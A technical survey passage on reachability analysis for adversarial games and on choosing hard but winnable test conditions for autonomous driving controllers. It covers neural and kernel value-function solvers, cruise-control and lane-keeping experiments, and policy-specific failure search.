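*Spectral Koopman-Hopf Formula for Reachability with Adversary* (Sutavani and Vaidya, September 2026) extended the approach to nonlinear games. It uses Koopman eigenfunctions as coordinates. These are functions of the state that grow or shrink at a constant exponential rate when both inputs are zero. In the paper's two-state example, sin(x₁) − 2x₂ grows at a rate of 0.8 and x₁ + sin(x₂) shrinks at a rate of 0.5. The motion with zero inputs is linear in these coordinates, although the original equations are nonlinear, and the tester can remove it as before.

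The inputs still push in directions that vary with the state. The method replaces each direction with its average over a sample of states, so the approximate value can be too high or too low. Alternatively, it finds limits on how strongly each input can act and computes two sets, one favouring the control and one favouring the disturbance, with the true set between them. These limits can be loose. In the two-state example, the control is three times as strong in the calculation that favours it as in the other, and the disturbance is a third as strong.

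In the paper, the control tries to reach the target. A tester who wants the disturbance winning set has to swap the two roles.

Sutavani and Vaidya tested the averaged version on robot arms. For a two-link arm with four states, the computed set resembled a grid solution but was somewhat larger. For a three-link arm with six states, the grid solver ran out of memory with 21 points per axis, or about 86 million in total, so they had no reference solution to check the result against. They report no run times.

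The optimisation can have several local optima, so Sutavani and Vaidya treat its result as a numerical approximation unless the user certifies that it is the global optimum. The bracketing sets need the same certificate. The coordinates also come from a neighbourhood of an equilibrium, such as the arm at rest. Adding more eigenfunctions is not guaranteed to eliminate the averaging error. *A Second-Order Reachable Sets Computation Scheme* instead expands the value function around individual trajectories, but this requires the value function to be smooth, and in many games it has kinks.

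### Discounting the future

Reinforcement learning, in which software improves its estimates from experience, can handle systems with many state variables and unknown dynamics. Its standard algorithms depend on discounting, which gives later events less weight. The value function for safety has no discount, so repeated updates converge to the right answer only from the right starting guess.

A solution comes from Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*. Discounting the metric directly would fail because it shrinks positive numbers toward zero. At a rate of 10% per second, a steady gap of 50 metres would count as only 0.3 metres after 50 seconds, so a safe future would look dangerous. They therefore limit the metric to values between −L and L and discount m(x) − L, which is never positive. Distant events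 then move toward the best possible score. In discrete time, the equation is:

*U(x) = min{ m(x) − L, γ · max over u of min over w of U(next state) }*

The discount factor γ is e^(−λΔt), where λ is the discount rate and Δt is the time step. The discounted value is Z = U + L.

If two guesses for U differ by at most 10 at every state, then after one update they differ by at most 10γ. Repeated updates therefore make all guesses converge to the same solution. A tester who changes the disturbance bound slightly can start from the old solution instead of starting over.

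The discount also distorts the value, so Z = 0 no longer marks the boundary of the disturbance winning set. Akametalu and colleagues show that Z is never below the undiscounted value, so every state with Z ≤ 0 is in the set. If the system always comes closest to a violation within T seconds under optimal play, every state with Z above L(1 − e^(−λT)) is outside the set.

In the braking example, the gaps that can be certified depend heavily on the discount rate. If L is 100 metres and the closing speed is 20 m/s, the cars come closest within 5 seconds and the true boundary is at 50 metres. With a discount rate of 0.01 per second, the two thresholds certify that gaps under about 45.0 metres are lost and gaps above about 50.1 metres are winnable. With a rate of 0.1, they certify only gaps under 9.9 metres as lost and gaps above 60.1 metres as winnable. But the lower rate slows convergence. With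 time steps of 0.1 seconds, an initial error is guaranteed to shrink to a hundredth of its size after about 4,600 updates at the lower rate and 460 at the higher one.

As in reinforcement learning, U can be learned from observed transitions alone. When the system moves from x to a next state y, the learner adjusts its estimate of U(x) toward the smaller of m(x) − L and γU(y). Akametalu and colleagues state this rule for a system with no free input, such as one whose policy is already fixed, and leave control choices to future work. In a game, the learner must also find the best control and the worst disturbance at each state.

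The experiments used grids. A control-only problem with two state variables, two possible control values and a grid of 161 by 161 points took about 1.5 seconds. The convergence proof assumes exact updates at every grid point, so it doesn't cover a neural network trained on samples. The two thresholds apply to the exact discounted value, so a learned estimate of that value doesn't provide a guarantee by itself.

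### Neural solvers

A neural network can store an approximate value function without a grid, because it computes the value at any state and time from a fixed number of parameters. In 2017, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* reported that neural networks used less memory than grids on two- and three-dimensional systems, but left open how the networks would scale. DeepReach, a later solver by Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin, is designed for problems too large for a grid. It trains the network on the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, so it needs no solved examples.

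#### The training loss

At each training step, the computer draws random states and times, evaluates the network and its gradient there, and substitutes them into the equation. The left side should be zero, and its distance from zero is the residual. The loss adds up these residuals and a penalty for any difference between the network's value at the final time and the metric. The penalty is needed because wrong solutions can also satisfy the equation, as the braking example showed. Training therefore starts near the final time and gradually extends backward.

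Suppose a network has learned h − v²/10 for the braking example instead of the correct value, h − v²/8. At 20 m/s, the slope of the learned value with respect to speed is −4, so its rate of change under optimal inputs is −20 + 4 × (6 − 2) = −4 metres per second, when it should be zero. This error adds to the loss, and further training would reduce it.

A low loss doesn't bound the error in the value, though. Training makes the residual small on average over the sampled states, but a proof would need a bound that holds at every state. Small residuals can also add up over a long game. Wetzlinger and Althoff conclude that a neural value function improves scalability but gives up all safety guarantees.

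#### Correcting the error

Testers can recover a weaker guarantee by running simulations. From each of many random starting states, they run the policy that follows the network's gradient, record the lowest value the metric reaches, and subtract that value from the network's prediction for the starting state. They use the largest difference as a correction and accept a state as safe only if its predicted value exceeds the correction.

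The faulty network above overestimates the value by v²/40, which is 10 metres at 20 m/s. If the tests cover speeds up to 20 m/s, the correction is about 10 metres. This moves the boundary at 20 m/s from 40 metres to the correct 50. At 10 m/s, it moves the boundary from 10 metres to 20, past the correct 12.5, so the tester loses some winnable starts.

#### What the probability covers

Suppose the tester used 688 random starts to find the correction. The chance that all of them missed the 1% of states with the largest errors is 0.99⁶⁸⁸, or about 0.1%. So with 99.9% confidence, fewer than 1% of states have an error larger than the correction. Scenario optimisation extends this argument to cases where the tester discards a few of the worst samples. **Conformal prediction** gives a related bound for the next random state. The chance that this state's error exceeds all 688 earlier ones is at most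 1 in 689, averaged over the samples the tester might have drawn.

These statements apply to states drawn at random from the sampled region. If the corrected safe set fills only a tenth of that region, up to 10% of the states in the set could still fail, so it is better to sample within the set. Even then, the failing states may cluster near the boundary, where testers look for difficult starts. The probability doesn't apply to a start chosen for being close to the boundary, because it isn't a random draw.

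The result is weaker still when there is a disturbance. One successful simulation proves that a start is winnable in a control-only problem, but in a game it shows only that the policy succeeds against the simulated disturbance, which is usually computed from the network's gradient. The policy might fail against another allowed disturbance, so the probability applies only to the learned policy against the learned disturbance. A failed simulation doesn't prove that a start is unwinnable either, because a better policy might have succeeded.

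### Estimating numerical errors with kernel methods

A tester can estimate how the error varies across the state space instead of applying one correction everywhere. *Verification of safety critical control policies using kernel methods* (Vertovec, Ober-Blöbaum and Margellos, 2022) does this for a game between two identical vehicles, using a grid with 21 points along each of three axes. At one state, the grid solution gave a value of 0.025, meaning that the pursuer can't catch the evader. But in a simulation using the strategies computed from that solution, the value was −0.01 and the pursuer caught the evader.

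They conclude that the grid had put the state in the wrong set. The simulation alone doesn't prove this, since the evader might have escaped with a better strategy than the computed one. But it does show that the solution was inconsistent near the boundary. The positions range from −1 to 1, so neighbouring grid points are 0.1 apart, and a value of 0.025 is only a quarter of that spacing.

Vertovec and colleagues measured the difference between the predicted and simulated values at 1,000 random states and times, then fitted a Gaussian process to these differences. A Gaussian process predicts the difference at a new state from the differences at similar states, using a kernel function to define similarity. Its typical error was 0.027, which is lower than the linear model's 0.043 but still larger than the value of 0.025 that led to the disputed verdict.

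The Gaussian process also gives a standard deviation, which is small near states the researchers have already checked. They acknowledge there is no reason to believe the numerical error is Gaussian, so the standard deviation is more useful for deciding where to run more simulations than for calculating a probability of error. The method also starts from an existing value function, so it doesn't make one easier to compute in many dimensions.

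### Choosing a method

The reported problem sizes aren't directly comparable because some methods solve easier problems. A fixed-time set takes less work to compute than a time-interval set, and a problem with only a control input is easier than one that also has an adversarial disturbance.

| Method | States | Run time | Disturbance | What the result certifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid, as run by Wetzlinger and Althoff | 4 | 197 s | Yes | Nothing without a check on grid error |
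| Exact decomposition, obstacle avoidance | 6 | Not reported | No | Exact in principle, apart from grid error |
| Zonotopes, obstacle at a fixed time | 2,001 | 84 s | Yes | Winnable starts for that time |
| Zonotopes, obstacle over an interval | 99 | 70 s | Yes | Winnable starts |
| Zonotopes, goal over an interval | 300 | 22 s | Yes | Winnable starts |
| Spectral Koopman-Hopf | 6 | Not reported | Yes | Bounds at a fixed time, if the optimum is global |
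| Kernel correction of a grid | 3 | Not reported | Yes | Nothing |

With up to about four state variables, a grid is usually the best choice because it handles nonlinear dynamics and unsafe sets of any shape. The tester can solve the problem on two grids of different spacing and treat states as undecided if their classification differs between the two.

For larger linear systems, zonotopes are the only method here that has produced certificates for systems with dozens of states under a disturbance. They also suit nonlinear machines that stay close to one operating condition, such as a drone near hover, if the disturbance covers the linearisation error. For a strongly nonlinear machine, the first option to try is splitting it into smaller subsystems. The tester can then run small computations on the subsystems, treating the states that link them as disturbances to certify winnable starts and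 as controls to certify unwinnable ones.

When a large nonlinear system doesn't split into smaller subsystems, testers can fall back on a neural solver. With a simulation-based correction, the solver can support a claim about a batch of random tests, such as "at least 99% of these starts are winnable against this disturbance", but it can't show that a particular failure was avoidable. For that, the tester needs a policy that provably succeeds from the same start against every allowed disturbance.

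Sometimes the tester only wants to rank states by difficulty to decide which to simulate first. Ranking states requires less accuracy than deciding whether each one is winnable, because adding the same amount to every value leaves the order unchanged. But errors that vary between states can still reverse the order. For example, the faulty braking network assigns 5 metres to a start at 20 m/s with a 45-metre gap, and 4 metres to a start at 10 m/s with a 14-metre gap. It ranks the faster start as safer, but the correct values are −5 and 1.5 metres, so only the slower start is winnable.

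## Choosing hard but winnable test conditions

Many test generators for self-driving cars produce crashes that reveal little about the car. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) reports several counts of who was at fault. In tests with a tool called AV-Fuzzer, other vehicles caused 151 of 192 accidents. In another project, where the other vehicles started at random positions and drove at constant speed, they caused all 1,109. Some of these accidents may still have been avoidable, because a good driver can often escape someone else's mistake. Li and colleagues call a failure a "false rejection" if the car could not have coped within its normal capabilities.

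The opposite error is false acceptance, where the test is so easy that a car with an unsafe control policy passes. Suppose two cars approach a merge at the same speed and collide only if both are within 5 metres of the merge point at the same time. If one starts more than 10 metres farther from the merge point than the other, they never collide, even if neither driver reacts.

Starting tests in the robust safe set prevents false rejections. Preventing false acceptances as well requires starting states that are hard but winnable, and Chou and colleagues propose looking for them on the edge of the set.

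### From the robust safe set to a test

The tester first computes the robust safe set and the disturbance winning set. They then pick starting states on the edge of the robust safe set, set a rule for choosing disturbances, simulate the policy from each start, and record which limits it breaks. The policy can be a black box because the simulation needs only its output at each step.

To find points on the boundary of the set, the tester fixes all the state variables except one and calculates which values of the last one lie in the set. In the earlier braking example, fixing the closing speed at 20 m/s puts the boundary at a gap of 50 metres. Closing speeds of 5, 10 and 15 m/s give gaps of about 3.1, 12.5 and 28.1 metres. A system with three state variables needs a grid over two of them, and each further variable adds a dimension to the grid.

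The computed set is often a union of overlapping polytopes, so some of the polytopes' endpoints lie inside the set rather than on its edge. For example, if one polytope covers gaps of 50 to 80 metres and another covers 70 to 200, the endpoints are 50, 70, 80 and 200. Chou and colleagues discard 70 and 80 because each lies in the interior of the other polytope. The same check finds the edges of holes in the set. A tester should also discard 200 if it is only the limit of the model's range, since nothing dangerous happens there.

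An even grid over the other variables samples the boundary unevenly, with few points on its steep parts. Chou and colleagues mention other sampling methods that give a more uniform spread.

The computed set has to be close to the true robust safe set. Chou and colleagues use sets that lie inside the true set, so every sample is winnable. But if the computed set is much too small, its edge lies deep inside the true set and the samples may be easy, which is why their hypothesis requires a "large enough" set.

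### Why the edge should be hard

Near the edge of the robust safe set, few control inputs keep the system inside it. In the earlier scalar system, the next state is 2x + u + w, with control |u| ≤ 1 and disturbance |w| ≤ 0.2. The robust safe set contains the states within 0.8 of zero. To stay there under every disturbance, the policy must bring 2x + u within 0.6 of zero.

| Starting state | Control inputs that keep the state in the robust safe set |
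|---|---|
| 0 | −0.6 to 0.6 |
| 0.3 | −1 to 0 |
| 0.5 | −1 to −0.4 |
| 0.7 | −1 to −0.8 |
| 0.8 | −1 only |

A policy that applies u = −1.5x but never uses more than 0.9 of the available control stays safe forever from any state within 0.7 of zero. From 0.75, the worst disturbance drives the state through 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.5 to 2.3, which is unsafe. A start chosen at random from the robust safe set has only a one-in-eight chance of landing in the band between 0.7 and 0.8 from zero, where this policy can fail, while every start on the edge of the set is in that band.

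Other policies fail from every starting state. Suppose a policy applies u = −1.2x, up to the full limit of 1. Under a constant disturbance of 0.2, it reaches an unsafe state in six steps from 0.8 and in fourteen steps from zero. Starting on the edge makes the failure happen sooner but isn't necessary to find it.

### Choosing the disturbances

A hard starting state may not produce a failure unless the disturbance is also hard. The backward recursion gives the tester a winning strategy inside the disturbance winning set, but the chosen starting states lie outside that set, so the tester can use that strategy only after the policy has made a mistake.

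Until then, Chou and colleagues use a rule of thumb that pushes the state outward. They calculate the smallest ellipsoid that contains the safe set, the set of all states that satisfy the requirement. Each state has a level, which is 1 on the ellipsoid's surface and lower inside. At each step, after the policy chooses a control input, they pick the disturbance that gives the next state the highest level.

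In the scalar system, the safe set runs from −2 to 2 and the level of a state x is x²/4. If the state is 0.7 and the policy applies −0.9, the next state is 0.5 + w. A disturbance of 0.2 gives a level of about 0.12, and a disturbance of −0.2 gives about 0.02, so the rule picks 0.2.

The rule uses only a one-step lookahead, and the ellipsoid reflects the shape of the safe set rather than how the system moves. For example, if the safe gaps between two cars range from 4 to 200 metres, the centre is at 102 metres. Based on the gap alone, the rule would widen a 150-metre gap, which makes a crash less likely. If the safe set has no upper limit, no ellipsoid can contain it. Chou and colleagues suggest stretching an ellipsoid in the unbounded direction or minimising the distance to the disturbance winning set directly.

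They also use simpler rules for particular machines. For example, within the disturbance bound, the car ahead can brake as hard as possible, or the road can bend as sharply as possible in the direction opposite to the car's drift. Yang and Ozay later developed a method that searches for failures of a particular policy using that policy's responses instead of such rules.

### Cruise control

Chou and colleagues first tested nine cruise controllers. All of them aim for the lower of two speeds, 20 m/s and the gap divided by a desired time headway. The proportional controllers apply a force proportional to the speed error. At 20 m/s, the weakest one brakes at the comfort limit only if the car is about 7.5 m/s too fast, and the strongest if it is about 1.1 m/s too fast. The proportional-integral controllers also respond to the sum of past errors. The predictive controllers solve an optimisation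 problem every 0.1 seconds to plan the next 0.2, 0.8 or 2 seconds.

The researchers shifted the boundary samples into the interior of the robust safe set to compare interior starts with starts on the edge. The table gives the share of runs in which each controller violated any part of the combined requirement. In each cell, the first number is for interior starts and the second is for edge starts.

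| Controller | Car ahead keeps its speed | Car ahead brakes as hard as allowed | Car ahead moves toward 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, gain 600 | 41% / 43% | 100% / 100% | 29% / 41% |
| Proportional, gain 1,800 | 25% / 26% | 100% / 100% | 19% / 24% |
| Proportional, gain 4,000 | 17% / 16% | 100% / 100% | 12% / 12% |
| Proportional-integral, gains 600 and 200 | 60% / 63% | 100% / 100% | 58% / 67% |
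| Proportional-integral, gains 1,800 and 400 | 49% / 42% | 100% / 100% | 52% / 48% |
| Proportional-integral, gains 4,000 and 2,000 | 42% / 31% | 100% / 100% | 45% / 36% |
| Predictive, 0.2 seconds | 19% / 28% | 100% / 100% | 13% / 20% |
| Predictive, 0.8 seconds | 15% / 14% | 25% / 23% | 12% / 11% |
| Predictive, 2 seconds | 15% / 14% | 25% / 29% | 12% / 11% |

Starting in the interior was often at least as hard as starting at the edge. The disturbances from the game gave a similar result. Seven controllers failed in every run, while the other two failed in 20% of runs from the interior and 15% from the edge. Chou and colleagues hadn't tuned any of the designs properly, so the failure rates can't be used to rank the three types of controller.

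#### Transient and persistent failures

Chou and colleagues explain the results by distinguishing two kinds of failure. A transient failure happens soon after a difficult start, before the controller has settled. A persistent failure comes from a disturbance that keeps pushing the system toward danger, so an easy start only delays the failure. They conclude that edge starts are better for finding transient failures, while the choice of disturbances matters more for persistent ones.

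An easy start can lead to a harder situation later. Suppose the desired headway is 2 seconds and the car ahead is travelling at 5 m/s. If the gap is large, the controller accelerates to 20 m/s and doesn't lower its target speed until the gap has shrunk to 40 metres. The cars are then closing at 15 m/s. Even if the controller brakes at the full comfort limit, matching speeds uses up about 38 metres of the gap, leaving less than 4 metres. A controller that started closer behind the slow car would never have reached 20 m/s.

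The proportional controllers also set a flawed target speed. Behind a stopped car, the target is zero only if the gap is zero, so the controller keeps creeping forward and breaks the 4-metre rule from any start. Ignoring the force limits, it also overshoots and crashes if the gain multiplied by the desired headway is less than four times the car's mass, or about 5,850. With a 2-second headway, the products are 1,200, 3,600 and 8,000, so the first two controllers should crash and the third should stop in time. When the car ahead braked as hard as allowed, the first two crashed in every run and the third crashed in about 14% of runs.

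The target speed can't explain every result, because the two predictive controllers with longer horizons have the same target but broke the 4-metre rule in fewer than 20% of runs.

The evidence for the other half of the explanation is weaker. Chou and colleagues say that the edge is usually harder when the car ahead speeds up, because the remaining failures are then mostly transient. But in that case, the edge was harder on the combined requirement for only four of the nine controllers, equal for one and easier for four. The same four controllers that found it harder also had more failures on the edge when the car ahead kept its speed. On average across all nine, the edge was slightly easier when the car ahead kept its speed and about two percentage points harder when it sped up. This change is in the predicted direction, but whether the edge was harder depended more on the controller than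 on the car ahead.

A policy that passes tests on the edge of the winnable set can still fail inside it. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), a study of four open autopilots, uses constraint analysis to find the most critical test cases, on the view that success in them implies success in less critical ones. Li and colleagues call an autopilot "rational" if this holds, and most of the eight they tested were not. An easier case leaves more safe options, but a policy can respond to it differently and choose an unsafe one.

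### Lane keeping

In the lane-keeping experiments, runs on the edge were never easier than runs in the interior. On a straight road, one proportional controller broke at least one limit in 45% of interior runs and 81% of edge runs, and one proportional-integral controller did so in 33% and 71%. The proportional controller also left its lane in 22% of interior runs and 58% of edge runs.

Part of this increase arises because Chou and colleagues chose the interior starts by scaling each edge start toward the centre of the lane. With a linear controller on a straight road, a start half as far out produces a trajectory half as large, as long as the steering doesn't reach its limit. If the larger trajectory stays within the limits, the smaller one does too. The results show that larger initial errors are harder, but not that the edge of the robust safe set is harder than other states equally far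 from the centre.

The disturbance also matters, as the results for the three predictive controllers show. On a straight road, none of them broke any limit, even from the edge. When the road bent away from the car's drift, the controller with the shortest horizon left the lane in every run from both locations. The longest-horizon controller left the lane in only about 1% of runs, but it broke some limit in 11% of runs from the interior and 44% from the edge.

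No disturbance rule was best for every controller. Against one proportional-integral controller, the bending road caused a lane departure in every run, while the ellipsoid rule combined with the game strategy did so in 63% of runs from the edge. Against another, the bending road caused departures in 1% of runs from the edge and the combined rule in 10%.

### Comma AI's driving software

Chou and colleagues then tested the 2018 version of Comma AI's open-source driving software. Its cruise control never crashed, but it often followed too closely, and it failed more often from the edge than from the interior under every disturbance rule. When the car ahead held a constant speed, the software broke the combined requirement in 15% of runs that started in the interior and 44% of those that started at the edge. When the car ahead braked as hard as allowed, the rates were 29% and 48%. Many of these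 runs broke the 4-metre rule, although the software's code includes a soft limit of 4 metres on the desired gap.

The lane-keeping results depended heavily on the interface between the software and the simulated car. With the original code, the car left the lane in every run under the ellipsoid and game disturbances. After the researchers changed one equation in the software's vehicle model, the car left the lane in 0.6% of runs that started in the interior and 3.8% of runs that started at the edge. It still broke some limit in more than 95% of runs, mainly the comfort limits. The lane departures with the original code may therefore reflect the mismatch with the simulator more than how the software would drive a real car.

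The bending-road rule was less effective than a straight road against the modified software. The software tends to overshoot when it corrects its position, and the bends happened to smooth out the overshoot. Testers should therefore include runs without a generated disturbance.

### Comparison with random search

Chou and colleagues compared their method with S-TaLiRo, a tool that searches for failures by simulated annealing. Simulated annealing is a random search that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck. They ran the tool 100 times on each of seven cruise controllers, with up to 100 simulations per run. The tool could choose both the starting state and the disturbance, with gaps of up to 200 metres.

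For Comma AI's software, S-TaLiRo found a violation in 68% of runs. In 51% of all runs, the violation started in the computed robust safe set, so it was certified as avoidable. The remaining quarter of the violations had no such certificate, though some may still have been avoidable. For the proportional and proportional-integral controllers, S-TaLiRo found violations in 93% to 97% of runs, and the violation was certified as avoidable in 88% to 93% of all runs.

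The researchers also started S-TaLiRo's runs on the edge, so that every failure was avoidable. S-TaLiRo then caused a violation in 69% to 100% of runs against the proportional and proportional-integral controllers, whereas the game disturbances had caused one from every edge start. Against Comma AI's software, S-TaLiRo succeeded in 58% of runs, compared with 48% for the game disturbances. These figures aren't directly comparable, because each S-TaLiRo run could try up to 100 simulations.

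In a final comparison, S-TaLiRo and the game strategy both started from 111 states in the disturbance winning set. S-TaLiRo found a violation from every state in 43 seconds, while the game strategy took 170 seconds. Chou and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the fact that the game strategy chooses any winning disturbance rather than the most aggressive one. Only the game strategy guarantees a violation from these states, but the speed difference matters little for finding avoidable failures because no policy could be sure of passing there.

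The two approaches can be combined. Chou and colleagues suggest using their starting states to seed a search tool, which can also handle requirements that their method can't. Bogomolov, Frehse and colleagues (2019) similarly used computed reachable sets to restrict where an optimiser looks for failures. On standard benchmarks, the search ran faster and found failures in more cases.

### Searching without a computed set

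If the robust safe set is too hard to compute, a tester can look for near misses instead. *Rapidly-exploring Random Trees-based Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Tuncali and Fainekos, 2019) proposes a cost function that guides the search toward collisions the car could almost have avoided. The search finds cases near the edge of the safe set but doesn't certify which side they are on.

*Teach-to-Crash* (2026), which uses language models to generate crash scenarios, judges avoidability from the car's motion in the last two seconds before a collision. It describes this check as weak evidence and not a substitute for reachability analysis. For instance, the policy from the earlier example, which brakes too gently from 60 metres away, crashes after about 3.7 seconds, but the crash becomes unavoidable after about 1.1 seconds, before the two-second window begins. The states in the window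 therefore can't show that better braking at the start would have prevented the crash.

Reinforcement learning can also replace part of the computation. Johansson, Molina Acosta and colleagues found in *Reinforcement Learning as an Alternative to Reachability Analysis for Falsification* that a learned search agreed well with reachability analysis for an adaptive cruise controller. The learned search could also handle actuator limits, which were difficult for their reachability method. A preliminary comparison of computing effort favoured learning. The learned values estimate how easily a disturbance can cause an unsafe outcome for that controller, so they don't show whether another controller would have avoided it.

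### Choosing operating conditions

Some test conditions, such as the grip of the road or the load in the car, stay fixed during a run. A tester can treat such a condition as an extra state p, with p(t+1) = p(t), and include it when computing the robust safe set. For a particular starting state, sampling the set's edge along p then gives the hardest value of the condition that is still winnable.

In the braking example, suppose b is the strongest braking the road surface allows. Against a worst-case disturbance of 2 m/s², a car closing at 20 m/s needs a gap of at least 400/(2(b − 2)) metres. On a dry road with b = 6 m/s², that gap is 50 metres. If the tester wants to start at 80 metres, the most slippery winnable surface has b = 4.5 m/s². As with a clock, the control side can use b as an extra state, so a policy that can't measure grip may fail a test that the computation labels winnable.

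In *Parameter Sensitivity Analysis of Controlled Invariant Sets via Value Iteration*, Yang, Rizzo and colleagues apply this idea to the disturbance bound. For each starting state, they compute the largest bound that some policy can withstand forever. They first assign every safe state the largest bound under consideration, then lower these values step by step. A state can keep a value p only if some control input leads to states with values of at least p under every disturbance within the bound p.

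In the scalar system, the largest disturbance that a policy can withstand is 0.5 for states within 0.5 of zero. Farther out, it is 1 minus the state's distance from zero, so it falls to 0.2 at a state of 0.8 and to zero at 1. Yang and colleagues found a similar shape in a two-state example, with a plateau in the middle and a steep drop toward the limits of one state. They suggest running more tests where a small change in the state sharply reduces the disturbance that a policy can withstand.

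The method has also been applied to a group of military camps that share mobile generators. Each camp has an energy store that must not run empty, and the parameter is the peak power demand. With two camps and eight vehicles, the model has 225 states. If the peak is 5 units, some policy can meet the demand forever from 165 of these states. The number falls to 125 for a peak of 6 and to zero for a peak of 7. A peak of 6 therefore gives hard tests that are winnable from just over half the states.

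The computation for 178,750 states took about 17 minutes, but building the model took more than five hours.

### Steering a physical test into the chosen state

A simulator can start in any state, but on a test track the tester has to bring real vehicles into the right positions at the right speeds. This is difficult if the tested car drives itself, because the tester doesn't control its speed. *Modelling and Control of Test-Scenarios for Validation of Autonomous Driving Functions* (Molina Acosta and Falcone, 2021) solves this problem by reversing the roles, so that the tester controls the other road users, such as a dummy pedestrian on a moving platform, and treats the tested car's motion as the disturbance.

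*Vehicle-in-the-loop validation of autonomous cars* (Molina Acosta, 2022) uses the goal version of the backward reachable set, with the desired arrangement of road users as the goal. In one example, a car turns at a T-junction while a pedestrian crosses the road. The test has three stages, the second of which ends when the car is 15 to 20 metres from the point where their paths cross and the pedestrian is 5 to 7 metres from that point. The third ends when the car is 5 to 10 metres from the point and the pedestrian is within 1 metre of it. During these two stages, the car drives at 4 to 5 m/s and the pedestrian moves at 1 to 2 m/s.

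Completing the second stage doesn't guarantee that the third is possible. If the car is 15 metres away and the pedestrian is 7 metres away, the pedestrian needs at least 3 seconds to come within 1 metre of the crossing point. By then the car has travelled at least 12 metres and is too close. But if the car is 20 metres away and the pedestrian is 5 metres away and moving at 2 m/s, the tester can keep the pedestrian at that speed. After 2.75 seconds, the pedestrian is half a metre past the crossing point and the car is between 6.25 and 9 metres away, whatever speeds it drove at. The tester therefore has to work backward from the last stage and aim for states from which that stage is feasible.

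During the test, a predictive controller updates the pedestrian's motion at every step, choosing only inputs that keep the next state in the next backward reachable set for every allowed motion of the car. To make the final test hard but winnable, the tester should place the last goal region just inside the edge of the robust safe set computed for the tested car.

The guarantee holds only while the car stays within the assumed bounds. If the car detects the pedestrian early and slows to 3 m/s, the test may never reach the intended state, even though slowing down may be the right response. The method also assumes linear motion along fixed paths. It allows the car's speed to change to any value within its range from one step to the next, so it may reject tests that are feasible in practice. Molina Acosta and Falcone demonstrated the method only in simulation.

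### Using the set as a supervisor

Once testers have found an avoidable failure, they can use the robust safe set to prevent it. Chou and colleagues place a supervisor between the policy and the machine. At each step, the supervisor determines which control inputs would keep the next state in the set under every allowed disturbance. It passes on the policy's input if that input is among them and otherwise substitutes one that is.

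In the scalar system, the supervisor corrects the policy that never uses more than 0.9 of the available control. At a state of 0.75, the permitted inputs run from −1 to −0.9, so the supervisor accepts the policy's input of −0.9. The worst disturbance then takes the state to 0.8, where only −1 is permitted. The supervisor replaces −0.9 with −1, which keeps the state from rising above 0.8.

Chou and colleagues demonstrated the supervisor on scenarios in which Comma AI's software had failed, and the supervisor kept the car within the limits. The policy can still control the machine in most states, which is useful if the policy is more comfortable or efficient than a controller designed only for safety. The guarantee holds only if the machine starts in the robust safe set, the model is accurate and disturbances stay within the assumed bound.

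A tester can also run the supervisor's check without letting it change any inputs, to find the first step at which the policy risked leaving the robust safe set.

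## Finding failures specific to one policy

To find the avoidable failures of one particular policy, the tester has to include that policy in the backward computation. The game then has a single player, because the policy fixes every control input and only the disturbance is free. If π(x) is the control that the policy applies at state x, the recursion is:

*P(k+1) = P(k) ∪ {x : there is a w in W with f(x, π(x), w) in P(k)}*

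The two-player recursion adds a state only if, for every control, some disturbance can drive the system into the set built so far. The one-player version requires this only for the control the policy chooses, so it adds more states. The starting set P(0) can be the unsafe set, but Yang and Ozay start from the disturbance winning set, so every state the recursion adds is the start of an avoidable failure.

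### A weak policy in the scalar system

In the scalar system, the next state is 2x + u + w, where the control u is within 1 of zero and the disturbance w is within 0.2. States more than 2 from zero are unsafe. Suppose the policy applies u = −2x but caps the magnitude of u at 0.6. When x is within 0.3 of zero, the policy cancels the state completely and leaves only the disturbance. Farther out, it applies the full 0.6 toward zero, and for positive x the worst disturbance makes the next state 2x − 0.4.

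Under the worst disturbance, the next state exceeds 2 if x exceeds 1.2, and it exceeds 1.2 if x exceeds 0.8. With each backward step, the boundary of the policy failure set therefore moves from 2 to 1.2, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and it tends to 0.4. The boundary of the disturbance winning set tends to 0.8. Avoidable failures therefore start from states with 0.4 < |x| ≤ 0.8, which make up half of the robust safe set.

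Starting from 0.45, a constant push of 0.2 moves the state through 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.2 and 2.0 to 3.6, so the violation occurs at the sixth step. Full control at 0.8 could have kept the state from rising, but the policy applied only 0.6, and the state moved to 1.2, from which no policy can guarantee recovery.

Ordinary simulation would probably miss this failure. With no disturbance, the state goes from 0.45 to 0.3 and then to 0, where it stays. Random disturbances rarely cause the failure, because they mostly cancel out. From 0.45, the state runs away only if w₁/2 + w₂/4 + w₃/8 + … is above 0.15, and this sum can be at most 0.2. If each disturbance is drawn independently and uniformly from the allowed range, the state runs away in about 0.35% of runs from 0.45 and about 7% of runs from 0.5.

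### Why the full set is hard to compute

The scalar policy is easy to work backward through because it has only three pieces: the constant 0.6, the line −2x and the constant −0.6. On each piece, the next state is a linear function of the current one, so the tester can solve for the states that lead into the target.

A neural network can have far more pieces. In a common design, each neuron outputs either zero or a linear function of its inputs, so the network is linear wherever the same neurons are active. Thirty such neurons allow up to 2³⁰, or about a billion, combinations of active neurons, although many never occur. The output of a predictive controller can jump between neighbouring states if its optimisation problem includes a choice such as whether to pass an obstacle on the left or the right. Sometimes the tester has no formula for the policy and can only run it.

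Running a policy forward is much easier than inverting it. Evaluating the policy at any one measurement gives a definite control input. Choosing which measurements to test is difficult, since an exhaustive search would need far too many.

### A backward search with one query per step

Yang and Ozay use the dynamics to choose the queries. They also let the opponent control the sensor noise, so the policy receives a measurement y instead of the true state x. If the sensor error is at most 0.15, for example, a measurement of 0.5 is consistent with any true state from 0.35 to 0.65. Their algorithm works as follows:

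1. Take the disturbance winning set, or an inner approximation of it, as the first target.
2. Find a measurement y at which every control input is risky. This means that for each control there is a true state consistent with y, and a disturbance, that together lead into the target.
3. Query the policy at y and record its control input.
4. Collect all the states consistent with y from which this input and some disturbance lead into the target. These states form the new target.
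5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the target overlaps the set of required starting states.

Step 2 is a small two-player game over measurements and doesn't involve the policy. When the dynamics are linear and the sets are polytopes, a linear program finds y, and step 4 requires a projection like the one in the two-player recursion.

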